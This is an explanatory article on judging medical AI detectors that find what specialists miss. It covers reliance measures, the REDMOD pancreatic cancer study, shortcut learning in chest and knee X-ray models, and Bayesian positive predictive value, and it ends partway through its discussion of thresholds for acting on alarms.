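# How Far to Trust AI Tools That Detect What Human Experts Miss

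## What does it mean for a machine to detect what experts miss?

A detector is a machine-learning system that analyzes a case, such as a scan, a heart tracing or a document, and reports whether something is present or how probable it is. Developers build one by giving a program many past cases with known answers and adjusting it until its output closely matches those answers. They don't have to specify which signs it should look for, so it can end up using features they cannot name, and it can sometimes find disease in an image that specialists have passed as normal, as in a Mayo Clinic study of pancreas scans.

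An alarm is a report that something is present, and an all-clear is a report that nothing is there. When a machine raises an alarm about a scan in which a specialist saw nothing, it may have found a real tumour or made a mistake, and the scan can look the same either way. How hard the disagreement is to resolve depends on why the specialist saw nothing and what ways there are to check who is right.

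### Three kinds of miss

Much of what experts miss is in plain view. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked while searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, which are small growths. They sorted the missed nodules by how long the radiologist had looked at them. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took to mean that the radiologist had not picked it out from the background. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked longer, and so had presumably seen the nodule and dismissed it.

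An expert can therefore miss a visible sign in two ways: by overlooking it, or by noticing it but weighing it wrongly, for instance by taking a cancer for a harmless lump. The line between the two is rough. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single time cut-off will misclassify some errors. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* puts the overlooked share higher, at 60–80%.

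A third kind of miss involves a pattern that no person can see, even when told where to look. The standard example, which has no direct medical use, is that photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, differ slightly between men and women. Ophthalmologists had never noticed this. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on about 2,000 photographs of diabetic patients' eyes. It identified the patient's sex correctly in 69% of new photographs, while ophthalmologists do no better than chance.

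*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, an earlier study by the same group, used a network to find which features of the retina differ, then trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise them. The ophthalmologists were guessing before the training and improved greatly afterwards. So a pattern that experts cannot see now may, once they are taught to recognise it, become a sign that they merely overlook.

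Most of the extra cancers that AI detects in breast screening may be ones that a person could have found. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, studied 46 Norwegian cancers that had surfaced between a clear screening and the next appointment. Three radiologists re-examined the old images, knowing where each cancer lay. They found obvious signs in 8 cases, subtle signs in 10 and non-specific signs in 9. In the other 19, they found nothing at the site that would have justified calling the woman back. A commercial detector marked the right spot in 16 of the 46 cases. Ten of those had obvious or subtle signs, five had non-specific signs, and only one was among the 19 in which the radiologists saw nothing to act on. The sample is small, and for an earlier version of the same detector on conventional mammograms,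 Moshina and colleagues cite a rate of 31%, much higher than 1 in 19.

### Four ways to check an alarm

What someone can do about an alarm depends largely on the kind of miss. Sometimes looking again is enough. In five of the eight Norwegian cases with obvious signs, the detector marked the cancer itself, so a radiologist who followed the mark would have had visible signs to examine.

Other alarms have to be checked with a different test. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity and does not show the valves, but EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released detector, analyzes ECGs for signs of damaged valves and weakened chambers. According to *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, such systems pick up patterns across the waveform that human readers cannot perceive. A cardiologist therefore gains little by rereading the ECG, but an ultrasound of the heart shows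 the valves directly.

Some alarms can be reliably checked only by waiting. The one invisible cancer that the Norwegian detector marked was in a 63-year-old woman screened in 2019. In 2021 doctors diagnosed a 15-millimetre early cancer at the marked spot. Reviewers who knew the site still saw no reason in the 2019 images to recall her. The researchers ran the detector only after the diagnosis. A doctor who had received its mark in 2019 could have ordered more imaging, found nothing, and still not known whether the mark was right.

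Some alarms can never be checked. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes with a detector's help. The experimenters knew which reviews were fake because paid writers had produced them to order. A website moderator usually has only the text of a suspicious review, and no second test or later event will reveal who wrote it.

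*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a maze to explain why this difference matters so much. If a machine reports only that a route from entrance to exit exists, the user must either believe it or solve the maze without help. Either way, person and machine together do no better than the better of the two alone. If the machine also draws the route, the user can trace it in seconds, accept it if it holds and do the work only where it fails. This can help even when the machine is less accurate than its user. Fok and Weld treat ease of checking as a spectrum, and most of the tasks that researchers study, including medical ones, are towards the hard end.

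How well users can judge a detector's reliability also depends on how its alarms can be checked. If a second look settles the matter, a false alarm takes a minute to dismiss, and the user quickly learns how good the detector is. If the check is an ultrasound, each alarm costs money and takes up a patient's time, but the hospital can keep a tally of the results. When only time can show whether an alarm was right, the tally takes years, and treatment in the meantime may remove the evidence. When no check exists, trust in an alarm rests entirely on how the detector did in somebody else's test on cases with known answers, and the user has to hope that those cases resemble the ones at hand.

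All-clears are harder to check than alarms because they come with no mark to examine. Even if an alarm marks the wrong spot, that does not prove there is nothing to find.

### From score to alarm

Most detectors turn the input into a number, and somebody chooses the threshold above which that number counts as an alarm. Saying that an AI detected something therefore means little unless the threshold is given. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that scores mammograms from 0 to 100. They ran it on 119 Swiss cancers that had surfaced between screenings. The detector would have flagged 46% of them with the threshold at 25, but only 25% with it at 50 and 13% with it at 75. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women, and even at 50 the detector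 flags about 13% of women without cancer. Screening had already missed all 119 cancers, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the detector does on ordinary ones.

The detector's score may look like a probability without being one. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested EchoNext-Mini on 45,878 patients of a Boston hospital. Its average score for a narrowed aortic valve was 0.40, but only 5.1% of the patients had the condition, so a doctor who read 0.40 as a 40% chance would have been badly misled. The scores were still useful for ranking patients. When one patient had a narrowed valve and another did not, the detector scored the first higher about 78% of the time.

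Once a threshold is set, a table of counts describes the detector's performance. Suppose 10,000 people attend a screening and 100 of them have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| All-clear | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. The base rate is the share of people examined who have the disease, here 1%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. This is the figure that matters to someone who has received an alarm, and it rises with the base rate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people had the disease, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and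 450 false ones, so two in three alarms would be true.

Every count in such a table depends on a reference standard, the evidence that the testers take as the truth. The standard was a biopsy for the Norwegian cancers and ultrasound for EchoNext-Mini. Without one, testers can tell that a machine's result differs from a doctor's, but not which is correct. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* likewise counts a discrepancy between two human readers as an error only when an appropriate standard shows that one of them was wrong.

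Reference standards also have faults. The hospital records that Otabor and colleagues used often left the field for a narrowed aortic valve blank, and a blank counted as healthy by convention. When they derived the diagnosis from the raw measurements, they found the condition in 278 of 40,606 patients counted as healthy. The study also accepted ultrasounds up to a year after the ECG. Isleyen and Bulut (2026), in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, object that a scan many months later may show disease that developed after the ECG. About three quarters of the patients had their ultrasound within 15 days, so the objection applies to a minority of them.

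### Trust and reliance

When describing how people use a detector's output, researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is the behaviour of following the output or overriding it. One can easily occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the advice because it is the best option available. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

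*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that found a moderate link between trusting a machine and following its advice. People who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the advice more often, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Those who scored lower made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

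A high trust score also doesn't show that people are relying on the detector well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. The goal worth measuring is appropriate reliance, which means following the detector when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

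### Eight patterns and two measures

To measure that, an experimenter has to know what the person would have decided alone. Usually, the person judges the case, sees the machine's advice, and then makes a final decision. The first judgment, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, code each pattern with three digits, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The last column below gives invented counts for a radiologist who reads 200 scans this way.

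| Code | First judgement | Machine's advice | Final decision | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | Agreement on the right answer | 129 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | Person drops a shared right answer | 3 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | Correct self-reliance | 21 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | Over-reliance | 7 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | Correct reliance on the machine | 12 |
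| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | Under-reliance | 18 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | Person escapes a shared error | 2 |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Shared error stands | 8 |

Experiments on automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output too much weight, are designed to produce pattern 100. Pattern 010 indicates the opposite failing, automation neglect.

An older way of scoring, which Raees and Papangelis found in about ten of their 22 studies, counts every right final decision as appropriate reliance. By that count the radiologist scores 164 out of 200, or 82%. But 129 of those successes are cases in which person and machine agreed from the start, and they would have come out the same with the machine switched off. Schemmer and colleagues therefore set aside the four patterns in which the first judgement and the advice are both right or both wrong, and compute two ratios from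 the rest:

- Relative AI reliance = cases 011 ÷ (cases 011 + cases 010). Of the cases in which the person was wrong and the machine right, this is the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance = cases 101 ÷ (cases 101 + cases 100). Of the cases in which the person was right and the machine wrong, this is the share in which the person held out.

For the invented radiologist, relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%, and relative self-reliance is 21 ÷ 28, or 75%. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 80% alone to 82% with advice. It would have reached 94.5% if the radiologist had chosen the correct answer in all 58 disagreements with the AI.

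Neither ratio means much alone. Someone who always ignores the machine switches to correct advice 0% of the time and holds out against wrong advice 100% of the time, while someone who always obeys it scores 100% and 0%. An intervention can also push the two ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), showing people similar example cases alongside the advice led them to switch to correct advice more often than highlighting features did, but to hold out against wrong advice less often than giving no explanation did.

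Reading the ratios together can also change the interpretation of a result. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw plain advice had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. This means they switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Such similar rates suggest a general reluctance to change their answers more than an ability to tell good advice from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. One would expect this reluctance where nobody can check the answer. The participants were also lay people, and the experimenters had picked the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time, so the percentages should not be applied to a clinic.

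Figures from different studies need similar care. Cabitza and colleagues report appropriate reliance of only 28% among more than 300 medical professionals. But they divide by all cases, and they count agreement on the right answer as a success only if the person's confidence rose. The three-step procedure is also somewhat artificial. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that in many real workflows people see the machine's output from the start, and that a person who has already committed to an answer may cling to it.

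A deeper difficulty is that both ratios are calculated with hindsight. If a detector's errors follow a pattern, a person can hope to learn when to overrule it. Schemmer and colleagues concede that if the errors are random, the best policy is always to follow whichever party is more accurate on average. Fok and Weld accordingly distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice was right in the case at hand, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following the advice was a sound policy given what the person could know. If a doctor follows a detector that is right 99 times in 100 on a case that nobody can check, and the detector is wrong, the doctor has over-relied by the first standard but acted sensibly by the second.

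## How can a detector be tested when no expert can see what it sees?

When a detector is meant to copy specialists, testers can score it against their opinion. For example, several radiologists read each scan, and their majority verdict counts as the truth. This fails when the detector is meant to find cancers that radiologists cannot see, because each one it found would count as a false alarm and lower its score.

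Testers therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone spotting the sign in the image. The strongest evidence comes from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of tissue, but the doctor has to know where to put the needle, and people with normal-looking scans rarely have biopsies. It is easier to give many people a second test that is more sensitive than the original scan. In the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, for example, some women whose mammograms looked clear had an MRI scan because a detector had scored them as high-risk. If only people flagged by the detector get the second test, though, the results can't show how many cancers the detector missed.

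Testers can also check a detector against later diagnoses. They take old scans, look up who later fell ill, and count those people's scans as positive. The controls are people who stayed well for some years after their scans. This standard is slightly imprecise for both groups. Somebody diagnosed three years after a scan may have had no tumour at the time, in which case an alarm would have been more a forecast than a detection. A control who was well after three years may fall ill in the fourth.

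### The pancreas study

Mayo Clinic researchers tested REDMOD, a detector for the most common form of pancreatic cancer, by checking its results against later diagnoses. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Mukherjee, Antony and colleagues, 2026) used abdominal CT scans of 219 people who were later diagnosed with the disease. Radiologists had originally seen no tumour or other suspicious feature on these scans. The scans preceded diagnosis by 3–12 months for 87 people, 12–24 months for 76 and more than 24 months for 56, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group. The 1,243 controls, matched by age, sex and scan date, still had no pancreatic cancer at least three years after their scans.

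The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* describes how REDMOD processes a scan. A program first outlines the pancreas and calculates 968 numbers that describe its appearance. During development, the researchers kept the 40 that carried the most information about the later diagnosis and overlapped least with one another. About 36 of these describe texture in filtered versions of the image, which separate fine patterns from coarse ones. REDMOD combines the 40 numbers into a score.

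To turn scores into alarms, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This rule gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, regardless of how much harm a missed cancer or a false alarm does. They trained REDMOD on 969 of the scans and tested it on the other 493, of which 63 came from future patients and 430 from controls. Two abdominal radiologists read scans without knowing the outcomes.

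| | REDMOD | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all future patients | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Sensitivity, scans more than 24 months before diagnosis | 68.0% | 23.0% |
| Specificity | 81.1% | 92.2% |

REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 future patients, with a median of 475 days between scan and diagnosis. It also flagged about 81 of the 430 controls. With only 63 cancers, the sensitivity is uncertain, and The ASCO Post reports a 95% confidence interval of 60.0–78.7%. The comparison for the oldest scans is even less certain, because only 56 people in the whole study had scans that old and only some of them were in the test set.

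Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* reports that the radiologists correctly cleared 92.2% of the controls. REDMOD caught nearly twice as many cancers as they did but raised more than twice as many false alarms, and anyone who flags more scans will tend to catch more cancers. REDMOD still has the higher sum of sensitivity and specificity, 154 to 131, but the researchers had set its threshold to maximise that sum. A fairer test would raise the threshold until REDMOD also cleared 92.2% of the controls, and then count the cancers it still found.

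It is also doubtful that all 63 cancers were invisible. According to *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* in GI & Hepatology News, the researchers call a cancer "occult" only if an expert finds no mass even on a second look. Yet the two radiologists flagged nearly two in five of these cancers and fewer than one in twelve controls. They were looking for pancreatic cancer and evidently noticed something in many of the scans, perhaps an indirect sign such as a widened duct. Only the remaining cancers are plausible examples of a pattern that no person can see.

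The researchers then ran REDMOD on scans from elsewhere. It cleared 81.3% of 539 people from several hospitals and 87.5% of 80 people in a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health. These tests measured only specificity, so a detector that never flagged anyone would have scored 100% on both. They don't show whether REDMOD can find hidden cancers at a hospital that contributed no training data.

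When patients had more than one scan, REDMOD produced the same result 90–92% of the time. Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain its alarms, but a detector that responded to a patient's age or build would be just as consistent.

REDMOD is the third such detector from the Mayo Clinic, and each new one has scored lower than the last. Khan, Belhaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, compare them by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first detector scored 0.98, the second 0.91 and REDMOD 0.82. *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection* notes that the researchers developed the first on 155 pre-diagnostic scans and 265 controls, with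 each pancreas outlined by hand. The larger share of controls in REDMOD's test cannot by itself explain the drop, because AUC does not depend on the ratio of patients to controls. More varied scans and automatic outlining may have made the task harder, in which case 0.82 is the most realistic of the three figures.

### What old scans cannot show

The REDMOD study is retrospective, using scans whose outcomes were already on record. It is also a case-control study. The researchers gathered future patients and controls separately, so they determined how common the cancer was in the study. About one in eight test scans came from a future patient, a far higher share than in any clinic, so an alarm was much more likely to be correct in the study than it would be in practice.

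Gathering the two groups separately can also introduce differences that have nothing to do with cancer. BMJ Group reports that the future patients averaged 69 years old and the controls 64, despite the matching. The pancreas shrinks and becomes fattier with age, so a detector that partly measured age would have had some success on these scans. The future patients may also have been scanned for different reasons, or on different machines. The people in the study were not ethnically diverse either, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

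No one acted on the alarms either, so the study cannot show what doctors would have found if they had investigated a normal-looking pancreas, how many healthy people would have had invasive tests, or whether earlier treatment would have prolonged anyone's life. GI & Hepatology News notes that there is no agreed procedure for following up such an alarm. Khan and colleagues, who reviewed the field in October 2026, knew of no study in which AI had changed the stage at which doctors found pancreatic cancer, the share of patients who could have surgery, or survival.

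A Mayo Clinic trial called AI-PACED is meant to fill some of these gaps. It is prospective, so the researchers enrol people and run the detector before anyone knows who will fall ill. The participants are aged 50–85, have recently developed diabetes, and have a high score on a risk formula based on age, weight change and blood sugar. According to the National Cancer Institute, they choose between three groups. The first has CT scans and blood tests at the start, after 6 months and after 12 months. The second has only the blood tests, and the researchers follow the third only through medical records. Follow-up lasts up to 36 months.

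The trial will count false alarms, the procedures they lead to, and the cancers doctors find at a potentially curable stage. It will also compare how soon the AI and ordinary radiology reports identify each cancer. But FindATrial's *Screening to improve early detection of pancreatic cancer in high-risk adults* lists it as a feasibility study with about 100 participants at one site. Even if one in 20 developed pancreatic cancer, there would be only about five cancers across the three groups, far too few to measure sensitivity. People who choose to have scans may also differ from those who don't. REDMOD remains a research tool until larger trials report, and the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved it for use on patients.

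### How a detector learns a shortcut

If REDMOD did partly measure age, it would be using a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the answer in the training data but is not a sign of the condition itself. Training favours any feature that reduces the program's errors, whether it is a tumour or a stamp in the corner of the image.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from people with pneumonia. A hospital that stamps a letter in the corner of its images supplied 450 of the 500 pneumonia images but only 50 of the 500 healthy ones. A program that ignored the lungs and reported pneumonia wherever it found the stamp would be right 90% of the time. If the developer then tested it on 200 new images from the same sources, it would again be right about 90% of the time, because the stamp would still appear mostly on pneumonia images. At a new hospital that stamps every image,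 it would report pneumonia in everyone.

Testing on held-out images shows that a program has not merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot expose a pattern that runs through the whole collection.

Many real shortcuts are traces of what doctors have already done. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents software for finding shortcuts, lists chest drains among the documented examples. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a detector that relies on drains will find patients who already have a diagnosis and may miss those who still need one. In another of its examples, the scanner's identity was enough to predict hip fractures perfectly. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives the example of the marks that surgeons draw on the skin around a suspicious mole.

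General-purpose AI models have the same weakness. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers asked a model to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Wiring, such as pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, was among the features that most influenced its answers. Such wiring suggests that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. Developers now often build several detectors on one large pre-trained model, and according to SHORTKIT-ML, a shortcut in that model can pass into all of them.

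### Shortcuts in chest and knee X-rays

The best-documented failure dates from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups published detectors that seemed to recognise the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind from similar data. Their 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negatives came from a single American hospital. A detector could therefore tell positives from negatives by any systematic difference between those sources, without recognising the disease.

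The detectors did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained detectors on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region, but these did just as poorly on the first collection. Simpler programs also performed worse on images from outside their training sources. The drop persisted when Spanish images counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of a positive case are unlikely to explain it.

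To find out what the detectors were using, the researchers made heat maps of the parts of each image that most affected the score. These often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small letter that marks the patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. This raised the detector's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a millionfold and cut those for the positive image to about 1/280 of their original value. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised its odds.

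The detectors had probably also learned something about the disease, but DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the detectors' performance to this. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review, published a year into the pandemic, that found no imaging model fit for clinical use, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

Models can also use features of the patient's body as shortcuts. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays of about 209,000 people, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. The models reached an AUC of 0.91–0.99 even at hospitals that had supplied no training images. Other models reached 0.87–0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

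Gichoya and colleagues tried to explain how the models predicted race but could not. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. The patients' diagnoses reached 0.61, as did breast density combined with age. Blacking out any one ninth of the image made little difference. The models could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

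An earlier study, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race on a much smaller set of patients. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that its training method may have lowered its AUC. The same study predicted patients' type of health insurance with an AUC of 0.70. Insurance leaves no mark on the body, but the model focused on the edges of bones and on joints, which suggests it was estimating age.

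An early version of the race study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), tested a disease detector directly, rather than a model trained to read race. The researchers trained a network to find disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and then trained a new final step to predict race from the values the network had calculated. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. The network had therefore kept a good deal of information about race, even though it was trained only to find disease. This doesn't prove that its diagnoses depended on that information. If they did, and doctors had under-diagnosed a disease in one group, the detector could learn to give that group lower scores, and a radiologist checking the same images would have no way of noticing.

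Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained a small standard network on knee X-rays from a large American arthritis study to predict which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. Nobody would take success at either task for a medical discovery. The Medical Independent (2025) quotes an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, which are modest scores but well above guessing.

According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the models picked up differences between clinics and X-ray machines. Presumably diets also differed between clinics. Some of the signal may have been anatomical, since beer drinking varies with sex and age, which both affect the knee. The researchers found that a model could learn the year an X-ray was taken, and that removing one clue only led it to use another. Hill says that for anyone using such models to discover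 new medical patterns, "the burden of proof just goes way up".

### Telling a hidden sign from a shortcut

The usual safeguard is external validation, which tests a detector on patients, hospitals and machines not used in its training. These tests exposed the COVID-19 detectors' reliance on shortcuts, but a lower score does not always mean that a detector relied on one. Khan and colleagues describe a program that predicts pancreatic cancer from the diagnoses in people's health records. It had an AUC of 0.88 in Denmark, where its developers had trained it on about 6 million people, but only 0.71 among American veterans. The two health systems may record the same illness differently, so the program could have lost accuracy even if everything it had learned was medically sound.

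A detector that scores equally well at new hospitals may still not have found a real sign of disease, because some shortcuts work everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that, at new hospitals, models could still recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from the front or the back. Hospitals tend to X-ray the sickest patients from the front, in bed, with a portable machine. A detector that used the direction of the beam as a sign of disease could therefore pass an external test, as could one that used race.

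Testers can look for such shortcuts by scoring the detector separately within groups of similar patients. If it relies on a hospital's stamp, its AUC within any one hospital should fall to about 0.5. If it relies on age, it should do badly among people of the same age. Testers can also try a collapsed-lung detector on patients who have no chest drain. Gichoya and colleagues trained models on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine and found that the models could still identify patients' race, which makes differences in equipment an unlikely explanation.

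Splitting the test cases into groups only works for features that somebody has thought of and recorded, and the groups soon become small. If REDMOD's 63 test cancers were split by age and sex, a group might contain 15. Finding 11 of those 15 would be compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 48% to 89%.

Researchers can also hide part of the image. If a detector still finds disease after the diseased organ has been covered, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth*, published in 2025, reports that this test gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray models. The scores showed no such evidence for models that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, although the researchers caution that a shortcut may still be present. A heat map can also be falsely reassuring, because a model may focus on the right part of the eye but use the wrong feature.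 Masking is least useful when the information is spread over the whole image, as it was for race.

Testers can also change a feature instead of hiding it, and leave the rest of the image alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that makes realistic changes to real chest X-rays for this purpose. Its developers were concerned that when two diseases often occur together, a detector might learn to report one from signs of the other, and would then miss the first when it occurred alone. If adding signs of one disease to an X-ray raises the score for a different one, the detector may be using such a shortcut. In the RoentMod tests, leading chest X-ray models appeared to do this. The method gives direct evidence of what affects a score, but only for changes that testers think to make and can make convincingly.

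The refried beans example suggests a way to test the data as well as the detector. Before trusting a new finding, developers can train the same kind of program on the same images to predict something the images should not show, such as which clinic took them. The 2023 paper *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applied a version of this test to four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. The researchers built programs that each responded to only one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and checked whether they could tell positive images from negative ones. The programs could do so in a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three curated by medical professionals.

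A success in such a test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the disease detector uses it. A failure rules out only the properties tested. A surprising success may also reflect real anatomy, as it did when networks learned to tell men's retinas from women's and ophthalmologists then learned to do the same.

REDMOD measures only the outlined pancreas, so it cannot use shortcuts such as letters in the corner of a scan or the position of the shoulders. But it could still be responding to the scanner or the patient's age, because the texture of an organ in a CT image depends partly on the scanner and its settings, and the texture of the pancreas changes with age. The external tests are evidence against some of these explanations, because a detector that confused the effects of an unfamiliar scanner with cancer would have flagged many more of the healthy people from other hospitals.

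A more telling test is whether the signal comes from the part of the pancreas where the tumour later appears. Differences in age or scanner would not be expected to point to that spot in one patient after another. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) says researchers are now investigating this. If the locations match, an alarm would also give doctors a better idea of where to take a biopsy.

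## How likely is a single alarm to be right, and when is it worth acting on?

Even if REDMOD responds to real signs of cancer, a patient whose scan sets off an alarm needs to know how likely the alarm is to be correct. That probability, called the positive predictive value, can be calculated from the base rate, the sensitivity and the specificity using Bayes' rule.

### From base rate to predictive value

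True alarms come from people who have the disease, so they make up a share of everyone examined equal to base rate × sensitivity. False alarms come from people without the disease, and their share is (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives:

Positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

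The table shows what to expect from a hypothetical detector among 10,000 people at two base rates. Its sensitivity is 73%, which REDMOD had in its main test, and its specificity is 88%, close to REDMOD's best result on scans from elsewhere.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 73 | 7 |
| False alarms | 1,188 | 1,199 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 5.8% | 0.6% |
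| Missed cancers | 27 | 3 |
| Correct all-clears | 8,712 | 8,791 |
| Risk of cancer after an all-clear | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly everyone is healthy in both groups, but the number of true alarms falls to a tenth. With the 81.1% specificity REDMOD had in its main test, the group with the higher base rate would have 1,871 false alarms, and only 3.8% of its alarms would be true.

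Even 0.1% is high for the general public. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023) puts the most common form of pancreatic cancer at 13 cases per 100,000 adults. At that rate, fewer than one in 1,200 of this detector's alarms would be true.

Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko (2026), in *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, make a similar point about PANORAMA, a study in which a detector outperformed a panel of 68 radiologists. In that comparison, 37% of the patients had pancreatic cancer, compared with about 1.6% of people in groups with a strong family history and 7.3% of carriers of one high-risk mutation. The detector's specificity was 84.6%. Even if it had caught every cancer, about 79% of its alarms would be correct at the study's base rate, 34% among the mutation carriers and 9% in the family-history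 groups.

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An alarm multiplies the odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). For the detector in the table, that is 73 ÷ 12, or about 6. Odds of 1 to 99 before the scan become about 6 to 99 after an alarm.

### Why all-clears deserve different trust

At a base rate of 1%, the detector's alarms are right 5.8% of the time and its all-clears 99.7% of the time. The all-clears are that accurate mostly because cancer is rare. Someone who declared all 10,000 people healthy without looking at a scan would be right 99% of the time. The detector gives an all-clear to 27 of the 100 people with cancer. An all-clear multiplies the odds of cancer by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, here about 0.31, so it cuts a small risk by roughly two-thirds.

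Alarms are more likely to be right, and all-clears more likely to be wrong, when a patient already has worrying symptoms. Suppose jaundice and weight loss lead a doctor to put the chance of pancreatic cancer at 30%. An alarm would raise it to 72%. An all-clear would lower it to 12%, which is still far too high to send the patient home. A hospital that has learned to rely on all-clears in routine check-ups could therefore make a serious mistake by relying on them for patients with symptoms.

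### The threshold for acting

A 5.8% chance of cancer is low, but it may be high enough to justify another scan. Let p be the probability that a patient has cancer. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the harm of scanning someone healthy, and M the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that a scan would have prevented in someone with cancer. Averaged over many such patients, scanning costs (1 − p) × F and not scanning costs p × M. Scanning is therefore better when

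p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M

An alarm is worth acting on when the odds of cancer exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

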